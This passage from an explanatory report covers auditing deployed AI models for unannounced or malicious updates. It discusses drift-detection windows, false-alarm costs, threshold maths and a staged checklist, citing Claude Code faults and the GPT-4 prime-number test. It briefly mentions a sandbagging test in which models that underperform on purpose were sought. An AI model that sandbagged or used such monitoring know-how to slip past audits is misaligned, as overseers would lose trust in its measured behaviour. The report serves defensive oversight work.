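One outside alarm came from a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code (InfoQ, 2026). She was right about the change, but ordinary faults had caused it. The faults didn't affect Anthropic's API, so a monitor that queried only the API would have missed them while Claude Code users got worse results.

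These accounts show that ordinary faults can suddenly change a model's behaviour, but none of them gives figures for how far the faults moved its calibration.

### Does the answer depend on the window?

Detectors usually compare a recent window of data with an earlier one. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that this makes drift detection ill-posed, because the result depends on where the detector divides the data. In the paper's example, the average of a measurement rises in steps from 0 to about 10. A detector that compares the first half of the data with the second finds a difference of about 5, half the real change.

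The length of the averaging window matters just as much. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions a day, and a fault cuts accuracy from 80% to 50% for one day. That day's score is 7.5 standard deviations below normal. Averaged over 30 days, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, or 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also point out that people usually can't verify an alarm, because real data don't come with a record of when the underlying process changed. They question whether detectors are useful in practice. On 11 data streams, a standard model retrained at regular intervals on all the data so far did better than all the simpler models that used a detector to decide when to start again. It came close to the best method overall, which did use detectors.

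That last result matters less for security. Gower-Winter and colleagues were testing how to keep a classifier accurate, but an auditor wants to know whether someone has changed the model. Retraining it every month wouldn't answer that, and might make the evidence harder to find. They also still see a use for drift detection, but say it should aim to explain where and how the data changed.

Using the fixed set of questions recommended earlier prevents false alarms caused by changes in what users ask. An auditor who knows when each update went live can also compare results from before and after it, without having to estimate where to divide the data. A provider can verify an alarm about its own model by checking its records and files. An outsider looking for unannounced changes still has to choose a time window and usually can't confirm what they find.

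The choice of questions can also mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including recognising prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that the March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes and the June version only 2.4%.

Every number in that test was prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, both would have scored about 50%. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but this test gave no evidence that the model had become worse at mathematics. Preventing this mistake required a balanced answer key, not just the same 500 questions both times.

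### What false alarms cost

False alarms would most obviously waste staff time. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, even though the problem was real and the company had all the code. Two unrelated experiments had made the bug hard to reproduce. A false alarm could take just as long to investigate, since staff would have to rule out the same causes without ever finding a fault.

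An investigation may also require access to users' conversations. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls stopped its engineers from examining many of the bad answers. Looser controls would speed up investigations, but every false alarm would then needlessly expose private conversations.

Extra checks delay harmless releases too. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the tool's standing instructions. It also added gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that might reduce the model's ability.

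A false alarm can lead people to wrongly accuse a developer or a model. During the 2025 faults, some users speculated that Anthropic was limiting the models' performance or had quietly changed them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The answers had got worse, but the company said it had never deliberately reduced quality. In the blind sandbagging test, three honest models were wrongly accused.

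Staff may also start ignoring alarms. When only 8% of alarms are real, someone who dismisses every alarm without reading it is right 92% of the time. Real problems are hard to notice among many harmless reports. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

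Let $C_F$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $C_M$ the extra damage from ignoring a malicious update. If an update has probability $p$ of being malicious, ignoring it costs $pC_M$ on average, and acting on it wastes $(1-p)C_F$. Acting is worthwhile if

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If a full investigation costs \$20,000 and a missed attack costs \$1 million, an alarm is worth investigating when it has more than a 2% chance of being real. An alarm with an 8.3% chance is therefore well worth investigating, although it is probably false.

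An auditor can also use these costs to choose between detector settings. Suppose a sensitive setting catches 90% of malicious updates with a 1% false-alarm rate, and a strict setting catches 70% with a 0.1% rate. The table shows each setting's average cost per update from missed attacks and false alarms, assuming one update in 1,000 is malicious and each false alarm costs \$20,000.

| Cost of a missed attack | No detector | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
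|---|---|---|---|
| \$100,000 | \$100 | \$210 | \$50 |
| \$1 million | \$1,000 | \$300 | \$320 |
| \$10 million | \$10,000 | \$1,200 | \$3,020 |

The sensitive setting is worse than having no detector if a missed attack costs only \$100,000, but it is clearly the best choice if a missed attack costs \$10 million. These dollar amounts are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses, as would the base rate. An auditor should therefore try a range of values and see whether the best choice changes.

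### Start with the cheap checks

An auditor doesn't have to choose between ignoring an alarm and investigating it fully. The ordinary causes above suggest an order that puts the cheapest checks first:

1. Repeat the same questions, at another time and if possible on other hardware. A shift that disappears was probably noise or a temporary fault.
2. Look for recorded changes to the instructions, sampling settings, number of bits per weight, routing or hardware, and check the signature on the model's files.
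3. Find out what kind of shift it is. Rotating the answer options and balancing the answer key will show whether the model has merely begun to favour one answer.
4. Run a second, more independent check, using new questions or a different method.
5. Only then stop the release, go back to the previous version or begin a full investigation.

A second independent check can save a lot of money. If it costs \$500 per alarm, running it on all 1,089 alarms from the first example would cost about \$0.5 million and leave 91 alarms, 81 of them real. Fully investigating those 91 would cost \$1.8 million, compared with about \$21.8 million for all 1,089.

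The second check would also wrongly clear nine malicious updates, at a cost of \$9 million. The total of \$11.4 million is still about half the cost of investigating everything. An alarm that the second check doesn't confirm has a 0.9% chance of being real, which is below the 2% threshold, so dropping it is right at these costs.

A staged response has been tested in lending, though on ordinary drift rather than tampering. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used data on 1.35 million loans to compare ways of maintaining a credit-risk model. Their staged policy left the model alone when the data had changed little, recalibrated its scores after a moderate change if ECE was high, and retrained it after a severe change. They assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. The policy cost about 73%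 less than retraining every year, and the model ranked borrowers only slightly less well.

In a security investigation, the auditor should save the original scores and a copy of the model's files before recalibrating. Recalibration can bring ECE back to normal and stop the alarm while leaving the altered weights in place.
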